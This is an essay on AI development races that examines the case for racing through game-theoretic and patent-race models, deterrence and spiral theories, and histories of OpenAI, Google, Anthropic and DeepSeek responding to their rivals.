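# How AI races affect the competition they are meant to win

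## What is an AI race, and what is the argument for running one?

An AI race is a contest in which developers gain by reaching advanced AI sooner than others. A developer can be a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, or a state programme. The prize is what the first to arrive gets and later arrivals do not. The lead is the distance between one developer and the next, measured in capability or in months. Companies and governments often say they must build quickly because a rival would get there first if they held back. This argument, the racing rationale, mostly leaves out how their haste affects the rival, who may speed up in reply, carry on as before or drop out.

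The two main AI races are among a handful of companies and between two superpowers, the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes both as held back only by money and physical limits. The races overlap, because American companies cite China when they argue against rules at home, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes. The companies' recent conduct has been mixed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for slowing frontier AI development. In early November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) put the company's pace of development at twice that of a year earlier. At the end of November Amodei delayed the start of training for the next Claude model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic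 delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

### Racing, and having a reason to race

Many people can be building AI quickly without being in a race in the sense defined above. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, illustrates this with a room of champions playing aggressive chess when all the prizes go to the best checkers player. They are playing chess, but without the incentives of a chess tournament, and anyone who came to win a prize has picked the wrong strategy. AI developers could likewise be rushing when it isn't in the interest of any of them, even selfishly. The title refers to cities that each haul a huge wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can get one, though nobody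 is sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city can't learn what is inside by watching other cities do the same.

Grace cares about the distinction because people use the word "race" to justify imposing large burdens on everyone else and not trying to negotiate, on the grounds that the other side is immovably committed to winning. Both justifications require that the payoffs reward speed, not just that people are going fast.

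One argument for racing is that the payoffs reward speed. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where a firm's profit at each moment is exp(αA − βB). A is the firm's own capability, B is its rival's, and α > β > 0. A firm that adds one unit of capability while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by e^α. If the rival adds a unit while the firm stands still, the firm's profit is divided by e^β. Development has no direct cost in the model, so without danger each firm would go at full speed whatever the other did, and both would end up richer because α is larger than β. US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has made the military case that "speed wins", as quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

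This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it makes the checkers comparison too strong for the AI industry, where some of the prizes clearly are for chess. But Grace's argument needs only that the danger from speed is large enough, for the developer itself, to cancel the reward. That danger is mostly a shared hazard, a catastrophe that would harm every developer whoever caused it. Fudenberg and Koh's model also includes a shared hazard, which is the only thing in it that gives a firm a reason to hold back. It also matters whose payoffs one counts. Writing in TIME in 2023, Grace pointed out that most people have little at stake in whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may have a great deal. A contest can therefore be a real race for the people who choose the speed even if everyone else only loses from it.

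### The dispute over a finish line

The benefit of speed depends on what there is to win. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a race needs a goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. The only candidate they find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a technological edge big enough to let its owner dominate the world. Proponents of racing assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, would provide this edge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept this for the sake of argument, then question it, because dominance may require a large lead and a rival that falls behind can steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

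In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that being first with most technologies gives a country a decisive lead. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but nobody "won" electricity or the motor car in a way that changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where being two years behind means having somewhat worse aircraft. He allows one exception, a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes unbridgeable overnight. But everyone he knows who expects a fast takeoff also expects humans to lose control of the result. He therefore objects to people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when discussing safety but as a winner-take-all contest when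 discussing China.

In Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that military AI capabilities keep accumulating, and that a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer its competitor, cripple its research or threaten it into permanent submission. Few advocates of racing say that this is the plan. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks them what a side that reached AGI a year or two early would do while the other caught up. Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre are friendlier to competition, but they too think that reaching the frontier first is not enough. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count at least five separate contests with China, including the integration of AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

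The case for a finish line therefore depends heavily on a fast takeoff. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American policy consensus to the beliefs that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish and that chips, factories and electricity would slow even a self-improving system. The doubling of pace at Anthropic makes rapid acceleration harder to dismiss than it was in 2023, though a doubling in a year is far slower than an overnight jump. Arbel and Tokson grant that an American lead is worth having even if the race has no finish line. But if they are right, that lead would not justify almost any sacrifice.

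### The racing rationale, premise by premise

Advocates rarely set the rationale out in full. In its usual form it has four premises:

1. If we do not build it, a rival will.
2. That would be worse than our building it.
3. Our speed makes that outcome less likely.
4. What we gain in this way outweighs the danger that our speed adds.

There is also a fifth, which usually goes unstated: our speed does not change the rival's.

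The argument that a rival will build the technology anyway is made about both companies and countries. Fudenberg and Koh describe the company version, in which each firm reasons that if it slows down, another will press ahead. The American think tank NIPP (2026) makes a strong version of the national argument, claiming that China favours arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat", knowing that the rule of law would hold the United States to any agreement. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disputed the national version, saying they saw no sign that China was pursuing an AGI race. What companies and governments have done since then can largely be checked against the record.

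By "worse," a government may mean worse for its own country, as Vice President J. D. Vance did when he warned that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", while a developer may mean worse for the world, because its rival is more careless or has worse values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the two because a nation could have a selfish reason to race without having a moral one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace recounts arguing about the moral version with friends. She suggests that any humans who manage to control advanced AI would have a similar chance of a good future. Her friends reply that the other side might be more foolish and lock in something worse, and that because the whole future is at stake, even a small difference in how it turns out depending on who wins is worth racing for.

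Whether speed keeps a rival from arriving first depends on how long a lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is hard to keep because knowledge leaks. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. That helped the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories and tacit skill that can't be downloaded. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander writes that most advances in method spread quickly or get stolen, while America's advantage in computing power does carry over into better models. If so, a country could keep much of its lead through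 chips, without rushing to use them.

The premises of the argument for racing start to conflict when one weighs the gain against the danger. Hegseth holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the more decisive one assumes the prize to be, the more dangerous the same assumptions make the race. A system able to overpower a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it if that state lost control of it. A nuclear-armed rival that sees such a system coming also has a reason to attack before anyone finishes it.

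Grace gives an example in which racing is the worse choice even though the rival is racing as fast as it can and putting no effort into safety. In her example, uncontrolled AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus another 7% chance of leaving the world stuck with something mediocre. If one's own side puts all its effort into safety, its chance of arriving first drops from 50% to zero, but the rival gets half the benefit of that work. Full safety is still the best choice in her model, because making the likely winner half-safe is worth more than the lost chance of winning. Grace says the model probably isn't very good, and the result depends on the rival being able and willing to use the safety work. But the example is enough to show that a rival's decision to race doesn't by itself justify racing too.

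The remaining assumption is about how the rival reacts. In a 2025 post on AI arms races for the forum LessWrong, Mateusz, then at the research group Convergence Analysis, finds that racing advocates sometimes accept that an American project would provoke a Chinese one but argue that it would be worthwhile anyway. More often, they say that China would race whatever America did. If that is false, a developer that speeds up may bring about what it fears, and the added danger in the fourth premise has to include the rival's extra speed as well as the developer's own.

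### Two games

A simple game shows what depends on these premises. Two sides each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or wait. Each cell in the tables lists one's own payoff first and the rival's second. Higher numbers are better, and only their ranking matters much.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

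| Assurance game | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Race | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If the rival races, the best response in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game is to race, and get 1 instead of 0. If the rival is sure to wait, the best response in the prisoner's dilemma is still to race, and get 4 instead of 3, but in the assurance game it is to wait, because waiting gets 4 and racing gets 3.

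An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. The assurance game also has two equilibria, one where both sides wait and one where both race. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both waited.

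How much a developer trusts its rival to wait affects its best choice in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If the rival waits with probability q, racing in the prisoner's dilemma yields 1 + 3q on average and waiting yields 3q, so racing is better by 1 whatever q is. In the assurance game, racing yields 1 + 2q and waiting yields 4q, so waiting is better when q is above one half. A developer in the assurance game that thinks its rival will probably race should therefore race too, even if both would much prefer that neither did.

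Grace's 2022 essay includes a game that shows how AI developers' incentives change with the level of danger. Each side owns ten units, and building costs one. A lone builder takes everything the other side has. With no further risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If there is also a probability p that everything is destroyed when anyone builds, building alone yields 9 − 20p on average, against 0 if neither side builds. Against a rival who builds, building yields −1 − 10p and waiting yields −10. Grace works through p = 50%, where the best course is to copy the other side. Solving for other values of p shows that the game remains a prisoner's dilemma up to a 45% chance of destruction and is an assurance game from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, waiting is better whatever the rival does.

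She invented the numbers and treated destruction as no worse than conquest. If destruction is ten times as bad, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper one stays at 90%, because in this game a second builder adds no danger beyond what the first has created. Someone certain that the rival will build therefore has reason to build too at almost any level of risk, though this depends almost entirely on that certainty. The result is close to the bleak view in a Lowy Institute commentary that states will race even towards probable catastrophe because they regard certain defeat as worse.

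Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, puts informed states in the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma, then lower the payoff from mutual racing because of the risks and the payoff from racing alone because dominance is doubtful. In the resulting game, a lone racer does no better than if both had waited. Roussel and colleagues find that either game is possible, depending mainly on how the harm from losing control compares with the winner's advantage. A less discussed possibility is the game theorists call Deadlock, in which both sides prefer mutual racing to mutual waiting, so there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses Deadlock payoffs for each round, and a social dilemma appears only once the risk builds up over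 the whole game.

If the rival can see the other side's choice before making its own, the unstated premise holds in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because a self-interested rival races whatever it sees. In the assurance game, the rival copies what it sees. Waiting then gives each side 4 and racing gives each side 1, so the premise is false and the argument for racing fails. The premise can also fail in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since a rival may wait in one round to keep the other side waiting in the next. With the payoffs above, waiting becomes the better choice in that game if it raises the chance that the rival waits by more than a third.

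## In theory, when does one racer's speed make rivals faster, and when does it make them give up?

In the two games above, a developer either races or waits, but real developers also choose how hard to race. A rival can therefore respond to pressure by adding effort, cutting back or quitting. In models by economists and political scientists, the response depends heavily on who is ahead and what the rival believes.

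### A contest for a prize of 100

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses how much effort to put in, where effort means money, staff and computing power, measured in the same units as the prize. A developer with effort x facing a rival with effort y wins with probability x/(x + y), and it pays for its effort whether it wins or not. Its average payoff is therefore 100x/(x + y) − x. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who analysed it in 1980.

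An extra unit of effort raises the developer's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)² and costs 1. The developer should add effort until the gain equals the cost, which happens when (x + y)² = 100y. Its best response is therefore x = √(100y) − y.

| Rival's effort | Best response | Chance of winning | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
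| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As a rival's effort rises to 25, the developer responds by working harder. Beyond 25, where the two sides are level, the developer works less as the rival works more, and at 100 it gives up because any effort would cost more than it brought in. Below 25, the developer's best response is to work harder than its rival, so it is the favourite and has a lead to defend. Above 25, the developer is the underdog, and each increase in the rival's effort lowers the return on the developer's own. If the rival makes no effort, the developer can win the whole prize with the smallest effort, and anything more is wasted.

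Escalation soon stops in this contest. If one developer puts in an effort of 4, its rival's best response is 16. The best response to 16 is 24, and the best response to 24 is just under 25. The best response to 25 is 25, so that is the equilibrium. Each developer then puts in 25 for an even chance of winning 100, though they would have had the same chance if each had put in 1.

In this model, a developer does not gain by racing so hard that its rival quits, even if it can commit to an effort x before the rival chooses. Once the rival has made its best response, the developer's average payoff is the square root of 100x, minus x. This is highest when x is 25, the effort the developer would have chosen anyway. Committing to 64 cuts the rival's effort to 16 but lowers the developer's average payoff from 25 to 16. Committing to 100 makes the rival quit but leaves the developer a payoff of zero.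 If the developer can't commit, a threat to choose 64 isn't credible, because its best response to a rival that did fall back to 16 would be 24.

A developer with a large enough advantage, however, can do best by driving its rival out. Suppose one developer gets two units of effort for every unit it spends. If both choose at the same time, each spends about 22, and the stronger one wins two times out of three, for an average payoff of about 44. If the stronger one can commit first, it does best by spending 50, which produces 100 units of effort. The rival then quits, and the stronger developer's payoff is 50. In this example, driving the rival out takes a two-to-one advantage and a commitment that the rival both sees and believes. With a smaller advantage, the best commitment leaves the rival in the contest.

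A larger prize also raises the effort needed to make a rival quit. If the prize is worth V, a racer responds most strongly when its rival's effort is V/4 and quits only when that effort reaches V. An effort of 100 therefore ends the contest if the prize is 100, but if the prize is 400, it provokes the strongest response, which is another 100. This makes it hard to argue both that advanced AI would bring lasting dominance and that a determined push would make the rival give up, because a rival that agrees about the dominance will be very hard to discourage.

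### More rivals and the pace of research

Economists began modelling races for patents in the 1970s, partly to find out whether competition speeds up research. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each pay for research at the start. A firm that spends more is more likely to make the discovery early, but the date still depends partly on luck. The first firm to make the discovery takes the prize. As in the contest above, a firm's chance of winning is its own rate of discovery divided by the total for all firms.

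Loury found that adding firms makes each one spend less, yet the first discovery comes sooner because more firms are trying. The contest with a prize of 100 follows a similar pattern. Each of n equal developers puts in 100(n − 1)/n², which is 25 for two developers, about 22 for three and 16 for five. Total effort rises from 50 to about 67 and then to 80. A new entrant could therefore discourage every existing AI developer a little and still make the first success come sooner.

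Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed the way firms pay and reversed the result for the individual firm. Each firm pays a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until someone makes the discovery. Leaving aside the fixed sum, a firm's expected profit is (Vh − x)/(a + h + r), where V is the value of the discovery to the winner, h is the firm's rate of discovery, a is its rivals' combined rate, x is its running cost and r is its discount rate.

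In Lee and Wilde's model, faster rivals shrink both a firm's expected prize and its expected running cost, because a rival's discovery also ends the firm's spending. In Loury's model, they shrink only the expected prize, since the firm has already spent its money. A firm without rivals in Lee and Wilde's model can go slowly, because the prize will still be there later. Rivals remove that reason for patience, and each firm's effort rises as their number grows.

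AI developers have both up-front and running costs. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, report that the four largest American cloud providers planned about $325 billion of capital spending for 2025, mostly on data centres and their chips. This spending resembles the up-front payment in Loury's model, although an owner that quits the race can still rent out the computing power. Salaries, electricity and rented chips are closer to the running costs in Lee and Wilde's model. So it's unclear from the two models whether another competitor would make a typical AI company work harder, though in both models another competitor makes the first discovery come sooner.

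### When a small lead is enough

In both of these models, a firm's past research doesn't affect its chance of making a discovery today, so no firm can pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) argued that such a contest is not really a race. In the paper's simplest alternative, a firm's chance of discovery grows with experience, and a firm that starts earlier always has more experience. A lone firm would expect a profit, but two firms that both kept going until one made the discovery would each expect a loss.

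Under these conditions the later starter quits at once, however small the other firm's head start, even though with luck it could have made the discovery first. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in profitable whatever its rival did. From then on the leader would never quit, and the follower, still short of that level, would have to. The follower can foresee this from the start, so it spends nothing on the race.

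Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small quantity. The result depends on the two firms not both being able to expect a profit from staying in. If they could, no head start would drive either of them out. It also depends on the follower having no way to overtake. To stay in the race, the follower needs some chance of becoming the favourite, not just some chance of winning.

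A follower can overtake the leader by making a breakthrough partway through the race. Suppose research has two stages, and a firm must complete the first before it can start the second. The less experienced firm may get lucky and finish the first stage sooner, which can put it so far ahead that the original leader quits. Because of this chance, the follower may keep going for a while or to the end, depending on the costs and odds. AI research looks more like this than like a steady build-up of experience, since a new training method can matter more than months of accumulated work. But if the leader can copy the new method quickly, the follower may not stay ahead for long.

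A follower can also overtake by making progress that the leader can't see. Fudenberg and colleagues model this as a race with a known number of steps, in which each firm learns what the other did only after the period ends. In an illustration where the prize is again 100, a firm can stand still for free, move one step at a cost of 8, or move two steps at a cost of 20 in each period. If both firms cross the finish line in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

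A follower two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then drops to the cheaper pace. Two firms that are level both sprint if they have four steps or fewer to go. When the follower is one step behind, each firm has to be unpredictable. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money by sprinting. If the leader were certain to take the cheaper pace, the follower would sprint and catch up. With the leader one step from the finish, in equilibrium the leader sprints 60% of the time and the follower quits 76% of the time.

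The sooner each firm learns what the other is doing, the smaller the lead that makes the follower quit. With no delay, any lead is enough. Secrecy therefore keeps close followers in the race. This matters for AI because, as Fudenberg and Koh note, developers' internal models can be ahead of the ones they have released. A developer that hides its progress to protect its lead may fail to discourage its rivals, and if they hide theirs, it can't tell when it can safely slow down.

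In this race, a larger prize lets firms that are level keep sprinting over a longer distance, but it doesn't bring back a follower that is two steps behind, because that follower expects to lose however large the prize is. In the simple Tullock contest, by contrast, even a weak rival always has some chance of winning, so a large enough prize makes the effort worthwhile.

### Leaders, followers and close races

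Later models have fewer sudden exits. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), research progress is partly random and the competitors respond to each other throughout the race. The leader puts in more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports much the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their work if the follower draws level.

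The contest for a prize of 100 reproduces part of this. When the two developers are equally productive, each spends 25. If one is twice as productive as the other, each spends about 22, and if it is nine times as productive, each spends 9. Spending is highest when they are level, but the stronger developer doesn't outspend the weaker one, because this contest happens only once. In a race that unfolds over time, the leader has another reason to spend, because a bigger lead now may allow it to slow down later.

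In a laboratory experiment, people behaved broadly as these models predict. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants at random in a patent race and gave some a head start. Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Those who started behind were also less likely to win.

If AI races work this way, the effect of speeding up depends on who does it. A follower that speeds up closes the gap and pushes the leader to go faster too. A leader that speeds up may discourage the follower, especially if the lead was already large. Both sides work hardest when they are level, so the race is most intense when a developer spends heavily to get ahead but ends up level with its rival.

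### Deterrence and the spiral

The racers in these economic models know what the prize is worth and what their rivals want, but governments often don't. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two accounts of how one state reacts when another arms itself. In the deterrence model, a show of strength makes the rival yield, while in the spiral model it frightens the rival into arming.

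In the deterrence model, a rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, but it may misjudge its opponents' strength or willingness to fight. Showing strength corrects the mistake, while a concession may reinforce it. According to the summary of Jervis in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide to strategic theory, states that follow this model must often go to extremes because moderation will look weak.

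In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe. It can't tell whether the first state's weapons are meant for attack, so it assumes the worst and buys weapons too. The first state knows that its own purchases were defensive and doesn't consider how they look to the rival. It therefore takes the rival's purchases as proof of aggression and arms further.

Jervis linked the two models to the two world wars in a later essay, *War and Misperception*. According to reading notes on the essay at adambrown.info, the First World War fits the spiral model, in which states tend to exaggerate an opponent's hostility when the two sides could have settled their differences. The notes match the deterrence model to the Second, in which the aggressors underestimated other countries' willingness to fight, but war would still have come if everyone had seen the situation correctly.

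The deterrence and spiral models are hard to tell apart in practice, because a rival that arms in response to a build-up fits both. Someone who believes in deterrence can conclude that the build-up was too small, while someone who believes in the spiral model can conclude that it was too large. Restraint would be a better test, but it is riskier if the rival is expansionist. A spiral also doesn't always require a mistake. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and one of its three types begins when a state knowingly threatens others by taking measures for its own security. Better information about the rival's intentions would help less in that case.

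A rival's response to a surge in effort can depend on whether the surge changes its view of the stakes. In the contest for a prize of 100, suppose one developer raises its effort from 36 to 64. If its rival still values the prize at 100, the rival's best response falls from 24 to 16, as the deterrence model suggests. But the surge may also lead the rival to think that losing would be worse than it had thought, which makes winning worth more. If it now values the prize at 121, its best response is 24, the same as before. If it values the prize at 144, its best response rises to 32. In this example, an increase of just over 21 percent in the rival's valuation is enough to make it raise its effort instead of cutting back.

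Deterrence can also fail against a rival that does want to expand. Jervis (1982) observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that it depends on how much harm the rival expects and how likely it thinks that harm is, so it can fail if the two sides disagree about either. Some people may welcome what was meant as a threat, for example an official who wants a larger AI budget and is glad that a foreign rival is visibly racing. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis described a worse possibility, that leaders deep in a conflict come to believe war is inevitable and striking first is the only way to limit the destruction.

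Deterrence usually aims to stop a rival from attacking, but a state that has given up on attacking may still build weapons. Anyone who expects an American lead to make China stop developing advanced AI must therefore go beyond the deterrence model and assume that China would see catching up as hopeless or too expensive. That is closer to the economists' discouraged follower, and it requires a lead that the follower can see and doesn't expect to overcome.

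Neither model supports the assumption, usually left unstated in arguments for racing, that one racer's speed doesn't affect its rival's. Racing would neither deter nor provoke a rival that would build at full speed whatever others did. Such rivals may exist, for instance if a government wants AI mainly for its own economy, but someone who assumes they face one can't also claim that racing will make it back down.

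### A shared danger, copying and an unknown finish line

In the economic models so far, the worst that can happen to anyone is to lose the prize and whatever they spent. A faster developer harms its rival only by making the rival less likely to win. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a contest like the one above as its leading example but adds a shared hazard.

The patent models also give the loser little or nothing, whereas AI developers learn a great deal from whoever gets there first. If the loser can copy enough to end up with 40 while the winner gets 100, they are competing only for the difference of 60, and equilibrium effort in the simple contest falls from 25 each to 15. In Billette de Villemeur's work on the cost of imitation, firms compete to be first if copying is expensive enough, but under other conditions the race becomes a waiting game in which each would rather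 let the other go first.

But copying also helps followers catch up, which keeps the race close in models with a leader and a follower. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players who had just benefited from a knowledge spillover invested significantly more in the next round. Imitation can therefore shrink the prize while giving a follower more hope of winning it, so its net effect could be to make the race faster or slower.

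Leads in AI seem to be short. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the share it loses. The capability that a company carries over into its next models loses value more slowly, at roughly 40 to 50% a year. Large companies with their own contracts probably switch models more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, who can switch very easily.

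Speed still has value when leads are short. The market on OpenRouter grew so fast that the typical leading model still on sale a year later earned only about 8% less than before, even though it had lost nearly all of its market share. A developer may therefore have good reason to hurry towards each release even if no release will drive its rivals out. The competition is more like a series of small contests than a single patent race, and a developer that follows in one contest can lead in the next.

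The lack of a known finish line matters most for the argument that a small lead makes followers quit. In Fudenberg and colleagues' models, firms know either how many steps remain or how the odds of discovery grow with experience, and they reason backwards from the end. With the costs used above, two level firms are sure to sprint when four steps remain, but not when five do. AI developers don't know how many steps remain, or whether there is a last one. A developer that thinks AGI is close may sprint while an equally advanced rival that thinks it is far off holds back. A follower that expects many more steps also has less reason to treat today's gap as final.

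## Have companies and governments sped up because their rivals did?

When one developer speeds up soon after a rival does, it may be reacting to that rival. But both may be responding to cheaper chips, a new training method or the same eager investors. To tell the difference, it helps to know what people wrote about their reasons at the time and whether they changed a plan after the rival moved. AI companies have left a fair amount of both kinds of evidence, and governments have left much less.

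### Companies founded in answer to other companies

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that aimed to build AGI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. Altman offered this argument for racing as a reason to start a new laboratory, and that December he, Musk and others announced OpenAI. Musk later sued the company, and the litigation made this email and many of the founders' others public.

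Fear of Google also affected OpenAI's hiring. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best researchers, because he thought DeepMind would otherwise beat OpenAI. Two years later he warned that OpenAI would fail against Google if it stayed on its current course, and in 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm that could raise far more money. The emails are good evidence that OpenAI was founded in response to Google's lead. They are weaker evidence that rivalry led to the profit-making arm, since the rising cost of computing power would have pushed even a laboratory without rivals to create one. They also don't show whether DeepMind sped up because of OpenAI.

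Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and the following year started a company that became another developer at the frontier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes their idea as a race to the top, in which a careful company develops safety methods that others adopt and attracts staff whom others then try to win back. On this account, the founders were motivated mainly by disagreement with other developers about how to build AI, rather than by fear that someone else would build it first. Amodei was writing more than five years later and in defence of his company, so his account is weaker evidence of motive than Altman's email.

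In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to offer Claude to customers because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime. So by Anthropic's account, its rivals' releases removed its reason for holding back. But Anthropic was a start-up that needed revenue to train its next model, so it would probably have had to release something before long anyway.

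Amodei writes that a race to the top works better for the leading company, but he now concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He weighs this against the leader's influence over its rivals. When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he thinks its record justifies the strategy.

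The admission is more credible than the defence because it runs against the company's interest. But Amodei doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has accelerated the field or how much safety it has gained in return. He also says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. The acceleration should therefore be weighed only against the extra influence that comes from leading, which is smaller than the whole effect of Anthropic's good example.

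### Google, ChatGPT and the reply three years later

Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 it reported that the company planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

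Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the clearest cases of one company provoking another. Microsoft wanted Google to react, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at a conference in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later, and that the version it had in 2022 still had too many problems. If so, ChatGPT brought Google's release forward by months and lowered the standard that the product had to meet. It's harder to say whether ChatGPT sped up Google's research. Google merged its two AI laboratories soon afterwards, but the cost of training large models was already a good reason to do so.

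The roles were reversed in December 2025, when Altman declared a code red of his own after Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on many benchmarks. In a memo, he told staff to prioritize improvements to ChatGPT over other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said that the model had been in preparation for months and that the code red wasn't the reason for the release date. The memo is evidence that OpenAI shifted effort towards competing with Google, but the timing alone doesn't show that the code red sped up the release.

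Both code reds fit the economists' finding that a leader works hardest when a follower catches up. In each case, a company that had felt comfortable reacted within weeks. It did so partly by moving people from other work, so total effort may have changed less than one would think from the memos.

Investors can also push companies to move fast. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing stock market listings at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for slower development in September 2026. AI shares fell that week. A developer might keep moving fast to satisfy its investors even if it knew that every competitor would slow down.

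### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and let anyone download it. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could do so well with modest resources, American companies would buy fewer chips.

American companies kept spending, but most of what they announced in those weeks can't have been a response to DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft had already said on 3 January that it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners unveiled Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1 came out, but a plan that large takes more than a day to arrange. Amazon and Alphabet published larger budgets in early February, but such budgets take months to draw up. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive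 order on AI safety the day R1 came out, which was also too soon to be a response.

Altman's reaction is better evidence. On 27 January he called R1 impressive, said it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and promised to bring some releases forward. But OpenAI had said in December that its next model, o3-mini, would arrive around the end of January. It came out on 31 January, so it probably wasn't one of the releases he brought forward.

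R1 had a more visible effect on what OpenAI shared. R1 showed users its full chain of reasoning, while OpenAI hid most of its models' reasoning so that competitors couldn't copy it. Within days Altman said OpenAI would show more and credited R1 with the change. He also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first language models with downloadable weights since 2019. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it.

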